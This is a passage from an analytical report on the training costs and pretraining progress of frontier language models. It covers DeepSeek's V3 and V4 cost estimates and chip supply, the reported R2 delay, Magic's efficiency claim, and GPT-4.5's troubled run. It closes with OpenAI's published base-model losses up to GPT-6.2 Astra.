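MiniMax, another Chinese developer, published an even smaller cost for its M1 model of $0.53 million, which covers three weeks of reinforcement learning on 512 H800s. It excludes an earlier stage in which MiniMax continued the pretraining of an older model for 7.5 trillion tokens, using 46 billion parameters per token. C = 6ND gives 2.1×10^24 FLOP for this continued pretraining, which would cost about $3.4 million at V3's speed and price. This estimate is more than six times the published figure and excludes the older model's original pretraining.

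### How the press and markets read it

The V3 figure became famous in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. Nvidia lost $589 billion of market value in one trading day that month, according to Beliūnas (2026), a newsletter on DeepSeek's finances. Investors seem to have concluded that good models would need far fewer chips. But the $5.6 million excluded R1's reinforcement learning and the experiments behind both models.

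People usually compared the figure with the cost of GPT-4. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models in academic work, compares V3's $5.6 million with estimates of $50 million to $100 million for GPT-4 and calls V3 significantly more cost-efficient. V3 probably was more efficient, but it came out nearly two years later and used newer chips and methods. The figures may also cover different things. The upper part of the GPT-4 range is close to what Cottier and colleagues estimate for hardware over that model's whole development, so it may include experiments.

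### Estimates of DeepSeek's wider spending

DeepSeek has not published its total spending, so outsiders' estimates start from the number of chips it has. The company grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a Financial Times report that High-Flyer had more than 10,000 Nvidia A100s by mid-2022. Dylan Patel, a chip analyst, guessed that DeepSeek had access to more than 50,000 Hopper-generation GPUs, which include the H100 and the H800.

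DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gives a lower figure in a leaked recording from May 2026. He tells investors that the company has computing power equal to roughly 20,000 H100s, much of it recent, according to Digital Citizen's *DeepSeek CEO Says Huawei's AI Hardware Can Replace NVIDIA Racks*. Patel's guess could still be right, because a count of Hopper GPUs includes weaker versions and chips that DeepSeek merely had access to. At $2 an hour, using 20,000 H100s for a year would cost $350 million, or 63 times the V3 figure. The same chips could complete V3's chip-hours in six days. However, this was DeepSeek's fleet in 2026, and it had a different one when it trained V3.

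Liang has not confirmed the recording, and Fortune (2026) reported in July that Bloomberg had not verified the transcript. But Fortune also cites people who said that Liang suspended a funding round partly out of frustration at online reports of his remarks. So at least some of the remarks are likely real.

The Low Down, a newsletter on Asia's digital economy, translated part of the transcript. In it, Liang says that half of DeepSeek's core researchers are labelling data and that the company can't afford as much high-quality labelling as its American rivals. If so, a cost calculated from chip-hours leaves out one of DeepSeek's main expenses. The company has more money now, having raised $7 billion in its first outside funding round, which closed in June 2026, and almost $16 billion in October, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*.

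### How much of research spending goes to final runs

Company accounts give a better idea of how much spending the cost of a final run leaves out. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an analysis for Epoch AI, compares OpenAI with MiniMax and Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models. The two Chinese companies listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose their spending on computing for research and development.

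| Developer | Period | Research compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The companies did not disclose the cost of their final runs, so Denain and Wu estimated it. For MiniMax and Z.ai, they took the compute of each released model, mostly from Epoch's database, and converted it into chip-hours and then dollars. They assumed a utilisation of 15% to 35% for pretraining and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, and repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values from those ranges. Because companies pay for training before a model comes out, Denain and Wu matched each spending period with the models released one quarter later.

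The MiniMax share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, though this is a lower bound because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo. Z.ai's reported spending covers computing services from other companies but not its own hardware, so its true share may be lower than 12.3%. For reinforcement learning, the main text gives a utilisation of 5% to 20%, but the appendix gives 1% to 10%.

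These are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently. Even so, only very large errors would turn 10% or 20% into a majority.

Denain and Wu also looked for signs that companies behind the frontier need fewer experiments because they can copy what works. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea but Z.ai's does not, and three companies are too few to settle it. Chinese developers may also have less compute to spare for research. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* quotes Lin Junyang, who worked on Alibaba's Qwen models, as saying that delivery requirements used most of his team's compute, while OpenAI and others put a huge amount into next-generation research.

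If final runs made up between 9.6% and 22.6% of DeepSeek's research compute spending, a final run of $5.6 million would imply a total of $25 million to $58 million. This is only a rough guide, since the shares cover all of a company's work in a year, not the development of one model.

### The reported delay of R2

DeepSeek did not release a new base design for 16 months after V3. R1, V3.1 and V3.2 all used the V3 design, as The Decoder pointed out when V4 appeared in April 2026. No model called R2 came out in between, though the industry had expected one in May 2025.

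*Upcoming DeepSeek AI model failed to train using Huawei's chips* (Olcott and Wu, 2025), a Financial Times article, cites three people familiar with the matter. They said Chinese authorities encouraged DeepSeek to adopt Huawei's Ascend processors after R1's release. DeepSeek had persistent technical problems training R2 on them, so it returned to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference, which means running a finished model. According to the same people, the problems with Huawei's chips were the main reason for the delay.

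Other articles, including insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025) and *DeepSeek delays new AI model amid Huawei chip issues* (2025), repeated the story but credited the same Financial Times article. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues* reports that DeepSeek could not complete a successful run even with Huawei engineers on site. KrASIA's *DeepSeek delays R2 launch over chip woes* (2025) mentions slow data labelling as a second cause, which fits Liang's alleged remarks a year later. The number of articles should not add much confidence, because they all rely on the same three anonymous sources.

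It is also unclear whether a pretraining run failed. R1 was V3 with more post-training, and DeepSeek may have planned to make R2 the same way. When DeepSeek released V4, it did not describe a failed run on Ascend chips, though its report on that model mentions testing some of its code on both Nvidia and Ascend hardware.

Later evidence is consistent with the claim that DeepSeek still trained on Nvidia chips. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, a November 2026 report by Will DePue, examines the published parameters of V4. A training run starts from random numbers, and the way software generates them depends on the chip. DePue recovered faint traces of those starting values and searched for the hardware that would reproduce them. Both V4 models matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which need a US licence for export to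 China. The method correctly identified the hardware for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed it. It identifies the chips on which DeepSeek started the models, and it is only a reasonable inference that DeepSeek trained them on the same kind of chip.

DeepSeek reportedly still plans to train models on Huawei chips. A Huawei-led team says it used 1,000 Ascend chips to post-train the larger V4 model, according to James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. Liang told investors that he expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), citing a Chinese financial newspaper, reports that the next model, V5, will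 train on Ascend. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, reports that DeepSeek plans to use the Ascend 950 and train in 2027.

Digital Citizen reports that four of Huawei's Ascend chips match one Nvidia GPU. DePue estimates that the larger V4 model needed 2,000 to 2,500 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs for two to three months, so the same run would need 8,000 to 10,000 Ascend chips. If each Ascend chip failed as often as an Nvidia GPU, the run would stop four times as often.

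### What DeepSeek disclosed about V4

DeepSeek released V4 as a preview in two sizes, Flash and Pro. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report, gives parameters and tokens for both, but its account of pretraining omits chip-hours, cluster size and cost. The table below estimates the missing figures using C = 6ND and V3's speed and price.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Compute | Cost at V3's speed and price |
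|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3×10^24 FLOP | $5.3 million |
| V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5×10^24 FLOP | $4.0 million |
| V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7×10^24 FLOP | $15.7 million |

The V4 cost estimates are rough. Newer chips do more work per dollar, but DeepSeek also had to spend time on problems with V4 that it avoided with V3. DePue's cluster estimate starts from the same formula, so it is not an independent check. At his assumed price of $70,000 per GPU, buying the cluster for V4-Pro would cost $140 million to $175 million, around ten times the estimated rent for the run.

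V4's pretraining was much less stable than V3's. Loss spikes kept coming back after rollbacks, and DeepSeek's engineers traced them to extreme values in the expert layers. The router, the part of the model that chooses which experts handle each token, seemed to make those values worse. The engineers found two remedies.

The first, Anticipatory Routing, keeps the router's latest update from affecting its next choice of experts. At each step, the model does its main calculation with the current parameters but chooses experts with the parameters from some steps earlier. The system makes those choices in advance and stores them, which slows training by about 20%, so it uses the method only when it detects a spike. It then rolls the run back a short way, switches Anticipatory Routing on for a while and returns to normal training.

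The second remedy keeps one set of numbers inside the expert layers between −10 and 10 and caps another at 10. DeepSeek says that both work but that it doesn't fully understand why. V4 also used Muon, the update method that caused trouble in Moonshot's trial run. DeepSeek avoided that problem by normalising the inputs to attention, so it did not need Moonshot's QK-Clip.

In DeepSeek's tests, V4-Flash's base model beat V3.2's on most benchmarks, though its pretraining took about three-quarters of the compute used for V3's. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* describes a July 2026 update that used fine-tuning to raise V4-Flash's score from 40 to 50 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine evaluations. V4-Pro, which used almost four times as much pretraining compute as V4-Flash, had scored 44.

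### Magic's claim of a fiftyfold saving

In September 2026 the American start-up Magic announced that it had matched V4-Pro's base model with about one-fiftieth of the compute, for roughly $0.5 million. It then trained a model with ten times as much compute as that, for about $4 million. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (Magic, 2026) compares the models by bits per byte. This measure adds up the negative base-2 logarithms of the probabilities a model gives to a text's tokens, then divides by the number of bytes instead of tokens, so it can compare models that split text differently. As with loss, lower is better.

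| Test text | V4-Pro | Magic, $0.5 million run | Magic, $4 million run | Magic's estimated saving over V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | 0.202 | 0.202 | 0.194 | 48 times |
| Research papers | 0.404 | 0.407 | 0.383 | 45 times |
| Solutions to mathematics problems | 0.678 | 0.647 | 0.587 | 127 times |

This is Magic's account of its own work, using tests it chose. Magic took precautions, such as using unpublished code and removing documents that overlapped with its training data, and an outside company, Fireworks, checked the rival models' scores. But Magic wants to build the best model for coding and AI research, and it deliberately gives less weight to subjects such as local news and sport. The estimated saving over V4-Pro is 120-fold on computer science papers but only 21-fold on mathematics papers. Moonshot's Kimi K3 wrote the mathematics solutions used in the test, which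 could favour any model trained on similar AI-written text.

Small differences in the scores also produce large differences in estimated compute. On private code, Magic's tenfold increase in compute lowered the score by only 0.008. If the test text happened to favor Magic's model by 0.004, that alone would affect the score as much as roughly tripling the compute. An error of that size could not explain a factor of 48, so a large saving on code is likely, though the exact factor is uncertain.

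Magic's $0.5 million, like DeepSeek's $5.6 million, covers the training run but not the research behind it. Magic says that its first attempts at larger pretraining runs kept failing and that the saving came from tens of separate changes to the model, the training method and the data. The cost of a final run is therefore a poor measure of capability unless the models share a recipe. Magic's $4 million model cost less to train than DeepSeek-V3, yet it predicts code better than V4-Pro.

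## GPT-4.5: a run reported as late and disappointing

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, became known for its expensive training, whereas DeepSeek-V3 had become famous for how little its training seemed to cost. Newspapers described runs that cost around half a billion dollars each, fell behind schedule and improved too little on GPT-4. OpenAI's research chief said the model had performed as projected. The two accounts conflict less than they seem, because the newspapers' sources mostly judged coding ability and value for money, while OpenAI judged progress along a scaling curve.

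### The forecast for GPT-4 and the hopes for its successor

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company forecast GPT-4's final loss. Its researchers fitted a scaling law to the losses of small models trained by the same method with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, then extended the law to GPT-4's full compute. They made the forecast soon after the large run began, without using its partial results, and tested it on OpenAI's own source code, which they had kept out of the training data. The forecast was very close to GPT-4's actual final loss.

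OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems, but the GPT-4 Technical Report warns that some abilities remain hard to predict. On one test, which asks whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out, larger models had done worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI could therefore forecast the next model's loss with some confidence, but not how useful customers would find it.

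The public expected another jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, encouraged that expectation. At Stanford in April 2024, he said with "a high degree of scientific certainty" that GPT-5 would be a lot smarter than GPT-4, according to the Fortune article *The $19.6 billion pivot* (Kahn, 2025).

A jump of that size would have needed far more compute than the next run had. OpenAI's engineers later said that the company treats a whole version number as a hundredfold increase in compute, so half a number is tenfold. In the invented scaling series, going from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP lowers the loss by 0.230, and the next tenfold increase lowers it by 0.082, just over a third as much. Anyone who expected a tenfold run to repeat the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would have been disappointed even if the loss had exactly matched the scaling curve's prediction.

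### What reporters learned about Orion

In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's GPT models were improving more slowly. Its sources were OpenAI employees, some of whom had used or tested the new model, code-named Orion. Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* quotes passages in which they said that Orion was better than earlier models, but that it improved on them by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Orion did better at language tasks but perhaps no better at coding. TechCrunch's *OpenAI reportedly developing new strategies to deal with AI improvement slowdown* (2024) reports that OpenAI had set up a "foundations team" to work out how to keep improving its models as new training data ran short. OpenAI declined to comment.

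Anonymous staff also said that Orion had matched GPT-4 a quarter of the way through its training, according to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. A normal run would look much the same, so this doesn't show that progress stalled after a fast start. If Orion's full run used ten times GPT-4's compute, the first quarter used two and a half times GPT-4's compute, and the model should have been about as good by that point. The remaining three-quarters only quadrupled the compute, which lowers the loss by about 0.05 in the invented series.

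A few days later, Bloomberg published a report that NDTV reproduced as *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Are Struggling to Build More Advanced AI*. Two people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI had finished an initial round of training Orion in September and that the model had missed the company's desired performance. In late summer, it had fallen short on coding questions it had not trained on, partly because it did not have enough code to learn from. OpenAI declined to comment on this report too. The report also described trouble with Google's next Gemini model and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus.

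Bloomberg's sources compared Orion's gain with the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which is harder to explain away than a comparison with GPT-3. By OpenAI's convention, both steps are tenfold. On the invented curve, the later step should bring four-fifths as much improvement as the earlier, and few testers would notice the difference. However, Orion was still in post-training, and the sources were comparing it with finished products. The two news organisations may also have spoken to some of the same people, which would make their agreement weaker evidence.

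The Wall Street Journal followed on 20 December with *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* (Seetharaman, 2024). According to the article's opening, which OODA Loop reproduced under the same title, the project had been going for more than 18 months, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had expected the model around the middle of 2024. In a further passage quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Next Big AI Effort GPT-5 is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive*, people close to the project said that OpenAI had done at least two large training runs, each lasting months, and that each run brought new problems and fell short of researchers' hopes.

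Seetharaman also reported that OpenAI was paying people to write new code and solve mathematics problems for Orion to learn from, and to explain their reasoning as they went. Hired writers can fill particular gaps, such as the shortage of code that Bloomberg's sources described, but they can't replace the internet as the main source of pretraining text. A thousand people writing 5,000 words a day would produce about 6.7 million tokens daily, or a billion in 150 days. At that rate, the estimated 13 trillion tokens used for GPT-4 would take more than 5,000 years.

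In February 2025 Kahn asked OpenAI whether it was admitting that it could not build a GPT model good enough to be called GPT-5. A spokesperson said only that the company was still improving its GPT and reasoning models and would share more when it was ready.

### The half-billion-dollar figure

The Journal's best-known figure is a cost of about half a billion dollars for each large run, which covers computing but not staff, purchased data or smaller experiments. It is almost certainly an estimate, since it is a round number applied to every run and OpenAI has not published a cost for any of them.

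The $500 million figure is plausible. At $2 an hour, it pays for 250 million H100-hours, almost the same as Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. At the speed of the invented run, those hours yield 3.6×10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at about 2×10^25 FLOP, so a run ten times as large would take about 2×10^26 FLOP and cost about $280 million. Lower utilisation or a higher rental price could easily account for the difference between $280 million and $500 million.

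Doubling the figure to conclude that GPT-4.5 cost a billion dollars to train would be a mistake, though. Denain and Wu estimate that the final runs of all the models OpenAI released over roughly this period cost $480 million in total, enough for one run of about this size but not two. A large run that did not produce the released model would count as a development cost, and it may have been a good deal smaller than the final one.

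### The argument over a limit to pretraining

The reports set off an argument about whether pretraining had reached a limit. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. At a conference in December 2024 he said that pretraining as people knew it would end, because computing power was growing and data was not. "We have but one internet," he said. Sutskever had helped build the earlier GPT models, so people had reason to take his opinion seriously. But he had left OpenAI months before Orion's training finished, and he now ran a start-up looking for a different approach.

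Altman responded publicly, "There is no wall." Platformer points out that this disputes what people took the reports to imply, but not the reports' specific claims. An OpenAI employee who posts as Adam.GPT wrote, in a post that Marketing AI Institute reproduces, that scaling up pretraining was "absolutely still a thing" and that OpenAI now had another way to scale, by giving a model more computing time for each answer. OpenAI had previewed its first such reasoning model, o1, two months earlier.

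Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a co-author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, called the laws "empirical regularities" and said he would bet on them continuing, though he was not certain. Anthropic was reportedly raising billions of dollars at the time, which gave him a reason to be optimistic.

Data was the most concrete part of the disagreement. Developers had already used most of the good text on the public web, and OpenAI staff said that pretraining Orion on AI-generated text had made it too much like older models. Anthropic told Kahn that warnings about such text were "very overstated" and that the data shortage was solvable. Both positions are consistent with scaling laws holding. A scaling law describes what happens when a developer adds compute and suitable data together, so a developer that runs out of data can no longer get the predicted gains, even though the law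 is correct.

The phrase "diminishing returns" caused further confusion. Scaling laws have always predicted diminishing returns, so they would be evidence of a breakdown only if returns shrank faster than the curve predicts. The reports gave no loss values, so readers could not check whether this had happened.

### The release in February 2025

On 12 February 2025 Altman announced that Orion would be released as GPT-4.5 and would be OpenAI's last model without built-in step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI released it on 27 February. Two former employees told Fortune that Orion was originally meant to be GPT-5. Lee (2025), in *OpenAI just released GPT-5—it just didn't call it that*, took the same view. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, gave a different explanation in *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*, an interview with Kantrowitz (2025). He said the number followed from the trend,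 since the model was one order of magnitude beyond GPT-4 when efficiency improvements were counted along with compute.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) compares the model with GPT-4o, the company's standard model at the time, and with o3-mini, a small reasoning model.

| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 62.5% | 38.2% | 15.0% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 71.4% | 53.6% | 79.7% |
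| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 36.7% | 9.3% | 87.3% |
| Questions in many languages (MMMLU) | 85.1% | 81.5% | 81.1% |
| Fixing faults in real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 38.0% | 30.7% | 61.0% |
| Paid freelance coding jobs (SWE-Lancer Diamond) | 32.6% | 23.3% | 10.8% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test, with the largest gains in competition mathematics and factual knowledge. o3-mini was far better than GPT-4.5 at mathematics despite being a smaller model. In coding, o3-mini fixed many more software bugs, but GPT-4.5 did three times as well on the freelance jobs. The claim that Orion was weak at coding is therefore true on some tests when it is compared with reasoning models, but not when it is compared with the older GPT models.

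Human testers showed a modest preference for GPT-4.5 over GPT-4o, choosing it in 57% to 63% of comparisons, depending on the kind of query. Chen had given Kantrowitz figures of 60% and "almost like a 70%".

The price made these gains look small. *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big*, another DeepLearning.AI article, reports that GPT-4.5 cost developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5—but ‘Orion’s’ capabilities already lag competitors*, puts this at 15 to 30 times the price of GPT-4o, which implies GPT-4o prices of $2.50 for input and $10 for output. A request with 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens cost 15 cents with GPT-4.5 and three-quarters of a cent with GPT-4o. The Information found GPT-4.5 more than ten times as expensive as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released that week and which generally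 scored better.

OpenAI may have set the price high partly to ration the model. Altman said that OpenAI did not have enough computing capacity to give it to everyone at once, so subscribers to the $200-a-month plan got it first. But a large model is expensive to run whatever the demand, because every token passes through more parameters. Outside experts guessed that GPT-4.5 had four or five trillion parameters, compared with 1.8 trillion for GPT-4.

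The original version of OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the model, stated that "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model". OpenAI deleted the line within hours without explaining why. The line appeared in a passage about tests of dangerous capabilities, such as hacking and help with biological weapons. The passage said that GPT-4.5 added no new frontier capabilities beyond those of OpenAI's reasoning models, which scored higher on most of the tests. Critics read the line more broadly, as an admission of failure. The sentence containing it also called GPT-4.5 OpenAI's largest language model and said it improved on GPT-4's computational efficiency by more than ten times.

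The system card also includes results consistent with this from METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models. METR found that an early version of GPT-4.5 succeeded half the time on tasks that take people around 30 minutes. Its quick experiments placed the model between GPT-4o and o1.

When OpenAI launched GPT-4.5, it said it was unsure whether to keep offering the model to developers. It announced the model's withdrawal only a month and a half later, according to tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*. OpenAI pointed developers to GPT-4.1, a much cheaper model, and switched off their access to GPT-4.5 in July 2025.

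### How the team described the run

In April 2025 OpenAI released a recorded discussion in which Altman questioned three people who had worked on GPT-4.5. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5* quotes much of it. The three had started the project about two years earlier, when they knew that a large new cluster was coming, and spent roughly a year preparing for the run. Their preparation included several very large trial runs to expose problems.

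This timetable starts in spring 2023, two years before April 2025, and would put the start of the main run around spring 2024. That agrees with The Information, whose sources said OpenAI was training Orion in May, and with Bloomberg's report that an initial round of training ended in September. A run on that schedule could not have produced a model by mid-2024, when Microsoft expected one. Either the preparation took longer than planned or Microsoft's expectation was unrealistic from the start.

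The trial runs may also explain some of the "at least two large training runs" the Journal reported. An outsider might take a large run that did not become the released model for a failure, when the engineers considered it a rehearsal. Chen didn't deny that there had been interruptions, and told Kantrowitz that OpenAI often stops a run, analyses it and restarts it, as it had with GPT-4 and the reasoning models.

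OpenAI began the main run with problems still unsolved, which the team said it almost always does because waiting for every fix would delay a run unreasonably. No single cluster had enough compute for a run this large, so the engineers had to spread it over several, which GPT-4's training software could not have done. The hardware was also new, and it failed often early in the run and much less once the engineers understood it. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, recalled the estimated time to completion shrinking from "let's say, two years" to something tangible as they resolved these problems.

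The software bug that took longest to find crashed the run only once in every hundred or thousand steps, and the crashes would have been easy to blame on bad hardware. Several other faults with different symptoms were unresolved at the same time. The engineers voted on the most likely cause, and the correct answer came last. OpenAI had written most of its GPU code itself, but in rare cases the program fell back on PyTorch, a widely used open-source library. The bug was in PyTorch's function for adding up a list of numbers, and most users would never trigger it. When an engineer fixed it, all the other outstanding faults disappeared too.

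Some changes the team made during the run helped more than expected. The effort took hundreds of people and almost all of OpenAI's attention, though the company could by then have retrained GPT-4 with a far smaller team, according to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*.

Limited public evidence suggests that the loss met the forecast. The team still relied mainly on loss measured on OpenAI's own source code, the kind of text it had used for the GPT-4 forecast, and said that this loss continued to fall predictably with scale. Individual components had scaled in surprising ways, but the forecast for the whole model could still have been accurate. Chen said that OpenAI projects each model's performance from earlier ones and that GPT-4.5 performed as projected for the next order of magnitude. However, he was talking about "performance", not loss, and was promoting a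 product released that day. Neither he nor the team gave a figure.

### Had pretraining stopped working?

The headline of Kahn's article of 25 February 2025 said that OpenAI's core strategy "has stopped working". If that means GPT-4.5's loss was higher than forecast, no public evidence supports it. The anonymous complaints were about coding, the size of the improvement and the cost, and people inside OpenAI could have made all of them even if the loss had matched the forecast exactly.

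GPT-4.5's benchmark scores fell short of what many people at OpenAI had hoped for, but they are a poor test of its pretraining. o3-mini had received extensive reinforcement learning on mathematics and code problems. GPT-4.5 had received months of ordinary post-training, such as learning from human feedback, but had not been trained to reason at length before answering. Comparing the two therefore mixes the effect of a larger base model with the effect of a new kind of post-training. GPT-4o is a fairer comparison, and GPT-4.5's mathematics score was almost four times as high. Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a larger run, because OpenAI had also changed its data and post-training.

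Giving GPT-4.5's base model the same reasoning training as a smaller one would have been the decisive experiment. OpenAI expected a benefit, since its launch post called models like GPT-4.5 a stronger foundation for reasoning. But if Epoch AI is right that GPT-5's entire final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, GPT-5 can't have been that experiment. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* argues that OpenAI could not have expanded post-training quickly enough to match such a large base model, because it would have run short of time and of compute for experiments.

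The critics were right about value for money. An extra dollar spent on post-training brought more improvement than one spent on pretraining, which is Epoch AI's main explanation for the smaller GPT-5. Customers faced a similar choice between GPT-4.5 and o3-mini, which tmychow describes as 50 times cheaper. Reasoning models write many more tokens per answer, but even if o3-mini wrote ten times as many, it would have cost a fifth as much, and it was better at mathematics. For most developers, GPT-4.5's greater knowledge of obscure facts and more natural writing did not justify the price difference.

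This was a judgement about prices and alternatives in early 2025, and both could change. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, told Kahn that reasoning models offered "lower hanging fruit" and expected the industry to concentrate on them for the next year. That is a reason to postpone larger pretraining runs until the easy gains are gone or chips are cheaper, but not to give them up. The engineers thought data was the more lasting obstacle. They said OpenAI's best models were no longer limited by compute and that further progress would depend on learning more from each token, through many small improvements of 10% or 20%.

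## GPT-5 to GPT-6.2: version numbers compared with pretraining progress

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was worse at predicting code than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. Outsiders could only suspect this until 22 November 2026, when Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which gives the losses of the company's base models since GPT-3.5. These figures allow a direct comparison between OpenAI's version numbers and its progress in pretraining. Pachocki admitted that they also gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, but thought the industry's need for shared safety measures was more urgent. He wants developers to agree on common limits for loss and other measurements.

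### The loss of each base model

OpenAI measured its base models on code from its own software that it had kept out of the training data. The table's values come from 日本時事新聞's *AI開発に共通の上限を、OpenAI主任科学者が提案 指標「パープレキシティ」の社内値を公開* (2026), a Japanese news article. The last column gives the change from the row above.

| Date | Model | Loss | Perplexity | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 0.986 | 2.68 | |
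| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 0.913 | 2.49 | −0.073 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.909 | 2.48 | −0.004 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o, o1 | 0.904 | 2.47 | −0.005 |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 | −0.028 |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1, o3 | 0.902 | 2.46 | +0.026 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5.1 | 0.893 | 2.44 | −0.009 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 0.888 | 2.43 | −0.005 |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 | 0.871 | 2.39 | −0.017 |
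| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.848 | 2.33 | −0.023 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.828 | 2.29 | −0.020 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 0.783 | 2.19 | −0.045 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.14 | −0.022 |
| November 2026 | Unnamed internal model | 0.732 | 2.08 | −0.029 |

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, assuming OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual. GPT-3.5's perplexity of 2.68 means that its predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among 2.68 equally likely tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra's perplexity is 2.14. GPT-3.5 typically gave the true next token a probability of 37%, and GPT-6.2 Astra gives it 47%.

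The loss fell by only 0.025 in the two years and nine months from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, then by 0.127 in the eleven months to GPT-6.2 Astra. Raschka welcomed the figures as evidence from inside a closed laboratory that pretraining has not reached a plateau. They are good evidence of that for 2026, but between 2023 and 2025 the loss of OpenAI's main models nearly plateaued, with GPT-4.5 the one large exception.

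### Which releases share a base model

The 13 published loss values cover 17 named models. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 have the same loss, as do GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4. The early reasoning models o1 and o3 have the same loss as GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, respectively. OpenAI presumably built each pair on one base model and changed only the post-training.

A new value doesn't prove that OpenAI trained a model from scratch. The company could have continued pretraining an old base model, as MiniMax did for M1. GPT-5.2's loss is 0.005 below GPT-5's, and either method could produce a difference that small.

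GPT-5.5 was the first released model to beat GPT-4.5's loss by a clear margin, 0.028, but the loss series does not support the common claim that it was OpenAI's first new base model since GPT-4.5. GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out two months before GPT-5.5, already had a loss 0.017 below that of GPT-5.2 and 0.005 below that of GPT-4.5. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, also dates the renewed improvement in pretraining to GPT-5.3. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, which also followed GPT-4.5, each had a distinct loss. The claim could still be true if all of these models were older bases with extra training, which loss figures alone can't rule out.

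In late 2025 there were also reports that OpenAI had not completed a full-scale pretraining run since GPT-4o. In *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the discussion forum LessWrong, gw (2026) treats it as common knowledge that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and links to the research firm SemiAnalysis. Taken literally, the reports are wrong, because OpenAI finished a very large run, GPT-4.5, and released it nine months after GPT-4o. But OpenAI soon withdrew GPT-4.5 from developers, and the models that replaced it had losses close to GPT-4o's. The reports are right in the sense that no larger run had yet produced a model that OpenAI kept in wide use.

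OpenAI had a base model with a loss of 0.876 in February 2025, but released GPT-5 that August on one with a loss of 0.893. At least part of the plateau in losses was therefore a choice to sell smaller, cheaper models and spend the compute on post-training, as Epoch AI argued at the time, rather than a failed attempt to improve. By September 2026 OpenAI could sell a model from a bigger run for much less than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 Astra costs developers $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so a request with 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens costs 3.5 cents, compared with 15 cents for GPT-4.5.

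### What a whole number meant

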